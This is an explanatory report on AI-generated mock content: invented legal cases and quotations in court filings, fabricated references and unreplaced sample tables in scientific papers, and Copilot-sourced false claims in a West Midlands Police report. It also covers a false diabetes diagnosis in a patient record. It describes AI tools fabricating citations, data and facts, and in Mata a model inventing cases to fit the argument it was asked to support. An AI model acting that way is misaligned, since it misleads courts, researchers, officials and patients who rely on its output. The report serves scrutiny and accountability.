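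Both judges said that the wrong draft had been released. Alaska's education commissioner gave the same explanation for her department's resolution. It may well be true in all three cases, since people do attach the wrong file. It explains why nobody had checked the text, but not why a draft contained false quotations in finished form.

Wingate removed the faulty order from the public docket so that nobody would cite it, and a note there records the replacement. Neals issued a new opinion in August, and Grassley complained that it did not mention the old one, which had been public for more than three weeks before it was withdrawn. Castel, by contrast, had kept Varghese public with a warning on it. Withdrawing an order protects people who have not yet seen it, but those who already have a copy need a notice of what was wrong with it.

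Wingate's new procedure is more convincing than either explanation. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it, which they could not do if the case did not exist.

### Why courts catch so many

A citation to an American court decision gives a volume, a series and a page, and usually only one case begins there. Anyone with access to the series, or to one of the free websites that carry it, can check in a minute or so whether the cited case is there. Readers had no equivalent way to look up Baby Boy Blue, because a patient in a case report has no public identifier.

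In court, someone also has a reason to check the citations. A lawyer is paid to find fault with the other side's brief and has a deadline for doing so, and few faults are as damaging as a case that doesn't exist. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to find such cases. Shahid found the fake cases in her order, CorMedix's lawyers found the false quotations, and the defendants in Mississippi asked Wingate to clarify his order. In each dispute, a party that stood to lose raised the problem. A reviewer for a scientific journal usually has nothing to gain from opening a reference, which helps to explain how the phantom article lasted for years.

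This protection weakens when the other side doesn't turn up, can't afford a lawyer or has no access to a legal database. Shahid did not take part in the original divorce, and if the appeals court had declined to hear her, the order would have stood.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Looking up a citation proves only that there is a case at that citation. Hicks, who works for a non-profit that offers a free lookup tool, acknowledges that the tool catches citations to nonexistent cases, but only "a careful read" reveals that a real case doesn't support the point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a quick skim may be falsely reassuring, because the case often comes from a related area of law.

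*Mata* had this problem too. Castel noted that, except for one case and part of another, the real cases in the lawyers' filing did not support the statements attached to them. If Schwartz had deleted every citation he couldn't find, a lookup would have found all the remaining cases, but the brief would still have been almost worthless.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, who learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the decisions he had cited. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the courts had decided. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500.

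His correction made the problem harder to find. Readers can fairly easily expose a false quotation by searching the decision for its exact words, but they can't check a false paraphrase that way, and the lawyer who wrote it can always argue about interpretation.

The published rulings reflect this. In the same list of 50 from January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented case, and the other three involved false quotations, alone or with other misuse of real material. I doubt many judges would think AI tools misdescribed real cases that rarely, though it's possible. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation a month later that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". If models continue to invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, Charlotin's count could keep falling without briefs becoming much more reliable.

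### When the origin stays unknown

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, in which the defence brief cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases were fictitious and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the court never established where the citations came from.

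Her denial isn't proof, but a false citation can reach a lawyer who never uses a chatbot, for example through a colleague's notes or another party's brief. In *Gharavi v. Google*, which Charlotin lists as a January 2026 ruling, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that came from Bloomberg Law, a reputable legal news and research service. The judge found that relying on it was an honest mistake and refused to impose a penalty.

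A commercial tracker of AI failures listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, although its rules exclude rulings that don't establish the origin of a false citation and its entry correctly reported the lawyer's denial. Charlotin's database shows its uncertainty more clearly. For 44 of the 50 January rulings, it lists the AI tool as "Implied", meaning that somebody inferred the use of AI, usually from the look of the errors. Most of those inferences are probably right, but any count of AI-invented citations depends partly on them.

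The Nebraska court struck out the two citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not need to settle where the citations came from, because a lawyer has to check that a cited case exists whatever its source.

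## Invented references and unreplaced sample data in scientific papers

Scientific papers have no opposing side that must check their references by a deadline. In 2026, two research teams each published a software check of the references in about 2.5 million papers. Both found a steep rise in references to publications that don't exist, but their totals differed greatly.

### The Lancet audit

The smaller total comes from a letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May. They examined open-access papers in PubMed Central, the free medical archive, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026.

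CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team used software to find fabricated references. For each reference with an identifier, the permanent number a database assigns to a publication, the software fetched the record under that number and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed by more than a harmless difference, such as an abbreviated title, the software searched four databases for the work. The team counted the reference as an ordinary error if the work turned up under another number, and as a fabrication if it turned up in none of the databases.

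One team's system flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The team put the system's precision at 91 per cent, so perhaps 360 of the flagged references are real publications that it failed to find.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase in false references, from 4 for every 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about 10-fold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

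In one 2025 paper on surgery to divert urine, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fake. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Publishers had not acted on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. That means they had acted on about 45 papers.

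### A larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

The team searched for the titles in two large research indexes and found 95.1 per cent of them. Many of the others belonged to web pages and other non-academic sources, or the software had misread them, so the team used a language model to remove the non-academic ones and clean up the rest. After a second search, 1.54 per cent were still missing, and the team looked for those in Google Scholar.

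Some real titles can't be found even then, and that was also true before ChatGPT. The team therefore measures the share of references that were untraceable before 2023, treats that as normal, and counts only the increase. If 10 references in 1,000 used to be untraceable and now 14 are, the team attributes 4 to language models. It can't tell which 4, so it never labels a particular reference as false.

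| Archive | False references, August 2025 (share of all references) | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 false references for the year by assuming that the trends continued to December.

One of the team's rules is to accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. This lets some invented references through, and would have let through Elsevier's much-cited sample reference. The team did find that more and more titles appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

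### Two answers for the same archive

Both teams covered PubMed Central, but their results for it differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 false references there in a single month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Per paper, the rate from Zhao and colleagues is more than 20 times as high.

Much of the difference between the two estimates probably arises because Topaz's team left out about 28 million references that had no identifier, and invented references are more likely than real ones to lack a valid one. As Practical Neurology points out, the team also tested how often a flagged reference was really false, but not how many false ones they missed. The other method can overcount. If authors began citing more reports and websites after 2022, and the cleaning step missed some of these, they would add to the increase and be mistaken for hallucinations.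 The true number for PubMed Central is probably somewhere between the two estimates, which is a wide range. The upward trend is much better established, since both teams found it with different methods and both found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

An audit of citations can also be wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced to a source. İlter withdrew the result in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader asked how the figures fitted together. The original program had read the references from PDF files. Where a space was missing, it joined an identifier to the next word and reported that the combined identifier did not exist. It had also counted fragments of tables as citations.

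İlter started again from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful cases by hand with help from an AI assistant. This time 13 of 9,012 references (0.14 per cent) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first program had flagged.

Subtracting the old rate partly protects Zhao and colleagues' estimate from this kind of mistake, because it cancels out any error that stays constant over the years. Still, İlter's rate is only about a third of theirs for arXiv. The surveys are a small sample from one field, so this doesn't refute the larger figure, but it is a reason to quote 146,932 as an estimate rather than a count.

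### Real titles with the wrong authors

Both large audits count only references whose titles don't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) used a broader definition for papers on computing education. It found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 had real titles but at least some false authors, and sometimes a false venue or year. Checking titles alone would not have caught these 17 references.

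Zhao and colleagues think such cases are few compared with the ones they count. But such cases were the majority in this small sample, so the large audits may be missing many of them.

One of the 17 cited a real paper on AI tools that write code, with the correct title and identifier, but listed three prominent computing education scholars who had not written it. This fits a pattern that Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv. Many of the authors in false references don't seem to exist. Those who do exist have published 69 per cent more papers and have 58 per cent more citations than authors in comparable real references. They are also somewhat more likely to have male names. Famous names appear next to their topics many times in a model's training data, so it is not surprising that the model produces them when it generates a list of authors.

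Researchers who cite invented work tend to be much less established. On arXiv papers with invented references, the last author had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than the last author on similar papers without them.

A false reference does little for its supposed author, since the work doesn't exist. The real references in the affected papers matter more for careers, and they also favour prominent researchers. If language models suggested those references too, the models are shifting credit in a way that no check for fabricated citations would detect.

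### The conference papers

Invented references also appear in papers by people who study language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) analysed all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on natural language processing. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references that seemed to cite a preprint or a paper in the field but matched nothing in the databases. The team then checked the suspect references by hand, stopping at the first false one in each paper.

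The manual check left 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 had 154 of them, or 3.7 per cent of that conference's papers. Nine out of ten papers that the software flagged were false alarms.

Some of the invented references were obvious. One gave a preprint number ending in 12345, and another carried the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", referring to a machine learning conference. The authors almost certainly didn't look at these entries, and apparently the reviewers didn't either. The following year, the organisers of ACL checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

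How far a few terrible papers are to blame for false references depends on what one counts. Of the 2,810 biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two false references. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the increase in untraceable references on arXiv came mostly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were untraceable, and they reject the idea that a few offenders are responsible.

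A few papers hold a large share of the false references. Topaz's team found 246 biomedical papers with three or more, and these must contain between 18 and 37 per cent of all the false references the team found. In İlter's 50 surveys, two papers had 11 of the 13 fabrications, and a single computing education paper had 7 of the 30 that Denny and colleagues found. Rejecting the manuscripts with the most false references would therefore remove many of them, but most of the affected papers would still get through.

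### Did AI write them?

Topaz's team says it cannot determine what caused the false references. Possible causes it mentions are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. The team found 11 papers in one surgical journal, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, that shared two core authors and contained 15 false references in total. That looks like the work of a paper mill, although paper mills can also use chatbots.

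The timing suggests that AI is responsible, but less clearly than the *Lancet* letter implies. The letter attributes the rise in mid-2024 to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But a paper written with ChatGPT in early 2023 should have appeared by that autumn. Zhao and colleagues see the same late rise on preprint servers, where authors don't wait for a journal. They suggest that the change came with later tools that search the web and assemble citations for the user.

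False references are more common in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier use of language models, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers show the same pattern. Language models are very likely the main reason for the overall increase, but a correlation can't show where any one reference came from. Sakai and colleagues note, for instance, that an author may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

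Occasionally a reference list contains better clues. In one of İlter's surveys, the same two invented co-authors appear on two references, and another entry credits a paper to "The AI Guy". A person could make one of these mistakes by accident, but probably not all of them.

### Numbers that no catalogue lists

There is much less evidence about invented data than about invented references. Anyone can check a catalogue for a cited publication, but usually the only other record of a measurement in a table is in the authors' own files. No team could check 97 million table cells against a database, so there is no equivalent of the *Lancet* figure for sample data in published papers. The evidence is mostly isolated cases and warnings.

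The clearest sign of sample data is a note that a language model has left beside it. In May 2026, 404 Media reported an example from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. The note read "the data in this table is illustrative" and included an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. It is reasonable for a model without results to supply labelled samples, but an author who submits the table without replacing them can't have read it properly.

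Anyone can search papers for such notes, but this catches only the most careless authors, because the table looks like any other if someone deletes the note and keeps the numbers.

Simple arithmetic can expose some invented numbers. If 20 people rate something in whole numbers from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a table that gives 3.47 is wrong. But this check can't detect an invented average that is possible, such as 3.45, and a language model that fills in a sample table will often produce possible numbers.

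Public datasets could spread the problem much further, because many papers can use the same one. Suppose somebody uploads a table of 5,000 patients, with their ages, blood pressures and whether each had a stroke, but doesn't name a hospital. If the uploader invented the patients for a programming exercise and used a formula to decide who had a stroke, a program that a researcher trains on the table will learn the formula and seem remarkably good at predicting strokes. Checking the dataset reference in the researcher's paper won't reveal the problem, because the dataset does exist.

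A health prediction paper that relies on a dataset of unknown origin may still be right, since the patients may be real and the uploader may have left out the details. High accuracy doesn't show that the patients are real, because outcomes generated by a formula are easier to predict than real illness. To check, readers would need details about where the data came from, such as which hospital collected them and when.

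Even researchers who commissioned the data may be unable to tell whether they are real. In Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*, a scientist named Victorson describes a project to standardise how researchers measure mindfulness. He didn't know whether the fraud had affected his data, but he scrapped them all because they came from the period covered by the indictment. Although this was deliberate fraud rather than forgotten sample data, someone reading a finished paper faces the same difficulty with far less information than Victorson had.

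### A year's ban from arXiv

Dietterich gave his example in a 14 May 2026 post on X announcing penalties for any submission with "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors had not checked what a language model generated. Besides the note about illustrative data, he listed hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. In such cases, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

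The penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's work before arXiv will take it. All listed authors are liable, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that the terms appeared in a thread on X, not on a formal page of arXiv's site.

The second part of the penalty, a permanent peer-review requirement, may matter more than the first. Researchers use arXiv to circulate papers before peer review, so the requirement would take away most of its value to them.

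Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, objected that the punishment was out of proportion. He agrees that people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references, but in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* he compares the offence to speeding, which should not bring the death penalty. Other academics on X called him a fraud and a "pathetic loser".

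Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder policy to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the offence, some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically only three times. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv won't suspend everyone. arXiv also treats adding an author without their knowledge as serious misconduct, and holds co-authors responsible only if they consented to the paper.

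These terms address the complaint about a lifetime ban fairly well. They don't settle how to treat a paper with 60 sound references and one false one, which is much closer to the typical case in the audits than a paper full of invented references. Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference alone should not bring an immediate penalty, because its origin is uncertain. The leftover note about illustrative data is stronger evidence than a false reference, since it shows that a model produced the table and that nobody read it.

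arXiv could avoid some of this difficulty by penalising authors for citing work that doesn't exist, wherever the reference came from. The Nebraska Supreme Court did much the same with its two fictitious cases. That would be easier to prove, although it would make a fair punishment for a single mistake even more important.

### Whether arXiv can enforce it

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the aim of the ban but doubts that it can work when thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references reach arXiv every year. He says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals, and that if they pursued only a few, the risk would be too small to deter anyone. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin is more positive about the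 ban, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills. She says research has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

Past results support Richardson's doubts. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found false references to be much more common in them than in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent citations still got past moderation. The team also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there after peer review. arXiv's moderators weren't auditing reference lists, so a system designed to do that should catch more.

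Sigurðsson says that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and that readers can report papers it has missed. He says there are plenty of possible tools, but testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt. He also says the ban enforces existing standards and is not a new rule.

Meanwhile, Gault (2026) reported in October that submissions had doubled in two years. According to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, authors uploaded 40,000 preprints in September, compared with about 30,000 a month from March to July. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, which Sigurðsson admits also delays good papers. arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint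 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Those totals don't show whether the ban has made authors more careful, because a growing server could still contain a smaller share of false references. Finding out would require repeating the audit on papers submitted after May. Dietterich says that arXiv is testing moderation tools that use language models but is still far from deploying them. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer review company and so has an interest in the answer, wants preprint servers to check references and code instead of relying on rejection. She says that papers arXiv rejects will go to another server and cause problems there.

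## Government decisions and patient records

Government departments and doctors' surgeries use documents to decide who gets money, who may attend an event and who needs treatment, so mock content in them can affect people within weeks, whereas a false reference in a scientific paper can go unread for years. The presence of mock content in a document doesn't show that it influenced the decision. One way to find out is to ask whether officials would have made the same decision without it, and whether they would still have had good enough grounds for that decision. The two answers can differ, as they do for the US health department's citations on "body literacy".

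### Seven citations for "body literacy"

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010, and provided $101 million for 2026. Three quarters of the grant money must go to "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest is for developing and testing new approaches. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes what happened when the department changed the conditions for both kinds of grant.

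On 23 June 2026 the department published notices for grant applicants. Their programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the department defined as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties, a branch of Planned Parenthood and a sex education organisation sued.

The notices cited seven articles. In a declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor reported that five of them could not be found as cited. Two of the five appeared to be entirely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

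The judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote that the cited studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the department's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the look of the errors and did not establish that anyone in the department had used AI. The count of five comes from one side in the lawsuit. But the department had a chance to produce the articles, and it told the court very little about the merits of its policy, saying that the emergency timetable ruled out a full discussion.

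The law required evidence here. A grantee can't replicate a programme that nobody has run. The department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". According to another declaration, which the department did not challenge, no existing curriculum both centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions.

Seven genuine articles would therefore not have solved the problem for the larger group of grants. One of them might have shown that girls who understand their menstrual cycles visit a doctor sooner when something is wrong. That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't be a rigorous evaluation of a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy.

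Genuine articles could have helped more with the smaller, experimental grants. Those projects don't need proof in advance, because their purpose is to obtain it. But the department had to explain why it was making every experimental project adopt body literacy when it had funded many other ideas in the past, and Cooper found that it had offered no explanation. A few real studies with promising results might have given it one.

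On 19 August Cooper held that the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably made or explained. He also found that the notices used vague terms, such as a ban on "normalizing" sexual activity, required abstinence teaching without addressing the evidence that it generally doesn't work, and abandoned earlier policies without acknowledging the change. The citations take up a few lines of the 61-page opinion, and the plaintiffs would very likely have won at this stage even if all seven references had been real.

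The ruling stops the department from using the new conditions while the lawsuit continues. It doesn't restore the grants that the department cancelled on 26 June, because Cooper was unsure whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims has the power to do so. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that more than 50 programmes were cancelled. One belonged to Children's Aid in New York, which was due to receive $936,700 a year until 2028.

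The invented studies probably did not cause those losses. The department based the cancellation letters on its priorities and on its view that some curricula normalised sexual activity among teenagers. Many of those priorities had appeared in a policy notice of July 2025, which another judge struck down that October. The department had evidently settled on its priorities well before it published the seven references, and it would probably have issued much the same notices without them.

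The references made the notices look better supported than they were. Without them, an applicant could have seen at once that the department had no research to offer on its central requirement. King County, one of the plaintiffs, had less than a month to design a new abstinence programme and told the court it had done "the best [it] could" with vague instructions. An applicant in that position who turned to the cited articles for help would have had trouble finding most of them.

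The department also seems to have dropped an evidence review that was well suited to this problem. It used the review, which was similar to expert peer review, to decide which programmes were eligible for replication, but the new notice for those grants doesn't mention it. Reviewers would start with a particular programme and examine what happened to the teenagers who took part. A list of references, real or invented, can't provide that information for a programme that had no participants.

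### The match that never took place

In Birmingham, England, the best-known piece of mock content was a football match. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group for the match, which considers advice from the police and other organisations, advised that no Maccabi fans should attend.

The decision drew heavy criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group's chair asked West Midlands Police to set out its evidence in writing. The resulting report, for a meeting on 24 October, said that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place.

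The home secretary asked Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine how the police had assessed the risk. His team collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Apart from the West Ham match, they mainly concern Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder.

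| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and that the figure of 5,000 was for a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The report merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and Dutch police knew of no significant disorder outside the city centre |
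| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
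| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The match is the only item that Cooke traces to AI. An interviewee from the force told his inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, adds that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee saw the evidence for this in confidence and doesn't identify every claim involved.

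Most of the other items exaggerate something that really happened. If an officer exaggerated it, the item is an ordinary error, and blaming AI for the whole list would understate the force's responsibility. The number of Dutch officers seems to be an example. The Dutch commanders say they mentioned 5,000 officers when describing the Paris match, while the chief constable told MPs the figure was a "professional assumption".

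### How the match got into the report

The force later traced how the false match had spread. According to Guildford (2026), a letter from the chief constable to the committee, the force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan. The commander noted the match in the plan. On 17 September the manager mentioned it when briefing the first meeting of the senior officers overseeing the operation. It then went into the report dated 23 October for the safety advisory group.

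That gave the force nearly seven weeks to notice. But after the first day, the officers who came across the match heard of it from a colleague or read it in a police document, with no sign that it came from a chatbot. Other officers would also expect an intelligence manager, in particular, to have checked it.

A recent match in England should also have been the force's best guide to how Maccabi fans behave there. The match stayed in the documents partly because nobody called the police in London to ask how it had gone, which would have exposed the mistake. Cooke found that the force had consulted only Dutch police, and apparently none of the forces that had dealt with Maccabi's more recent European matches.

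### What the ban rested on

Several accounts overstate the importance of the false match. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) begins by saying that the inspectorate found that false AI intelligence "was used to justify" the ban. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct, says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision".

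The dates don't support this. The group decided on the ban on 16 October, after the police had briefed it orally at two meetings. Cooke studied recordings of both. He found one discrepancy in the first, about the burning of Palestinian flags, and none of the written report's inaccuracies in the second. The reference to the West Ham match reached the group eight days after its decision.

The written report could still have affected whether the ban stayed in place. The chair had said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so members could have changed their advice on 24 October. But the match was a weak argument for a ban, because the sentence about it gave only an opponent, a competition and a date, and mentioned no trouble between fans. The group would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without that sentence.

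Some of the false claims about the disorder in Amsterdam reached the group before the ban, and the Home Affairs Committee describes the force's view of that disorder as the "tipping point". On 9 October the chair wrote to the police asking for a "slightly more clear rationale", because others had challenged the idea of excluding away fans. The officer in overall command replied by letter the next day, claiming that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslims. The committee understands that some of the questionable information in his letter came from an AI search.

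The request for better evidence therefore led to worse evidence. Similarly, when a reviewer asked for more experiments, the research agents in Tokyo added some that nobody had run. The committee thinks the safety group should have tested the police case instead of repeatedly asking for a fuller one, which gave the force a chance to "further harden their evidence".

Even so, some evidence supported the ban. There had been serious disorder in Amsterdam. The police also had intelligence, in which they had high confidence, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. This was a reason to worry about the visiting fans' safety, and it might have justified keeping them away or protecting them more heavily. In public, the force said much more about the danger from Maccabi fans than the danger to them, which made it hard for outsiders to judge which response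 was right.

### Errors that pointed the same way

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's recommendation and how strongly it made its case. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read new information as if it fits.

The list of inaccuracies supports this finding fairly well. Apart from the West Ham match, there are seven, and all of them exaggerate either the disorder or the danger posed by the Maccabi fans. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors that understated them. The most telling error is the claim about the river, which presented a Maccabi fan who had ended up in a canal as a victim of Maccabi fans. The official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, described the incident correctly.

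The force's early plans reflected what Cooke calls a genuine wish to accommodate the away fans, but it changed its mind after an online meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October and a review of Dutch reports. Nobody can establish exactly what the commanders said, because the force didn't record the meeting and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email eight days later.

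Police also heard from few people who might have disagreed. They spoke to a national Jewish security charity, whose regional representative warned that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. But they did not consult local Jewish representatives until after they had made their recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee notes that the force therefore missed a chance to hear from people with a different view of the fans. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

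Confirmation bias makes mock content more dangerous because a language model often gives the answer that the question suggests. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to support his argument in *Mata*, and it invented cases that did. Nobody has published the wording of the Birmingham queries, so it isn't clear whether the same thing happened there. But an officer who already believes that a group of fans is violent has little reason to check a claim that they threw people into a river.

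### "We do not use AI"

The force's first explanations of the match were also wrong. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that it had come from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI," and explained that an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled", according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report.

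Six days after the second hearing, the chief constable wrote to the committee to correct this. His later letter shows how the mistake could have arisen. A football officer had searched Google for Maccabi's last match in Britain, and the intelligence manager had separately used Copilot. The chief constable had described the officer's Google search instead of the manager's use of Copilot.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his preparation. Others in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January, and he had already answered a question about AI in December. The committee called his failure to look into it "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

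If the tactical plan had included the note "Copilot search, 5 September, not checked" beside the match, the silver commander could have checked a fixture list before copying the match into the report. Even if he hadn't, the chief constable could have opened the plan, seen the source and answered the MPs' question correctly.

In August 2026 the IOPC announced it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

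The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban may help, but the committee saw evidence that the earlier use of Copilot was already unauthorised, so the ban will do little unless someone can tell when staff ignore it.

### A diagnosis from "456 Care Road"

The third case is smaller, but its mock content had a more direct effect. In 2025 a London man who did not have diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. Fortune reported that his GP practice had used an AI tool to summarise a hospital document, and that the summary included a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The summary listed the source as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road".

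That address looks like something from a software demonstration and would probably have made a reader suspicious. A member of staff did spot the errors and correct them, but then saved the original version by mistake. The false diagnosis went into the man's record and was the only reason he was invited.

The NHS's representative called this a one-off human error. The opposing view is that it was a predictable result of using a tool that can write a false diagnosis into a draft and depends on busy staff to remove it. Somebody did save the wrong file, so both descriptions fit the facts, but the second is more useful for deciding what to change.

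Suppose a practice processes 1,000 hospital letters a month, and the tool makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its summaries. Competent staff catch 95 per cent of these mistakes, but lose 2 per cent of their corrections through a slip like the one in London. Of the 10 bad summaries each month, they miss an average of 0.5 and lose another 0.19 after correcting them. The practice would therefore put about eight seriously false summaries into patients' records every year. Each could truthfully be called human error, but the total would be predictable to anyone who knew the rates.

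These rates are made up, and the true figures could be much lower. A practice would need to measure the real rates before it could call a mistake a one-off.

An unnecessary eye test is a fairly mild consequence, and this patient could easily notice the error because he knew he didn't have diabetes. An invented blood result or drug allergy would be harder for a patient to recognise. The error might then stay in the record until a doctor who had never met the patient relied on it.

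### Invented references in policy documents

Most invented references in government documents seem to have affected decisions less than the cases above. In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, and officials replaced the references without changing the report's main conclusions. Those conclusions probably never depended on the missing studies.

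Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year education plan, published that August, had at least 15 citations to sources that don't exist, according to CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. One, for a film called *Schoolyard Games*, matches a made-up example in a University of Victoria style guide. Elsevier's phantom article spread through research papers in much the same way, though an AI tool may have copied the sample citation into the education plan.

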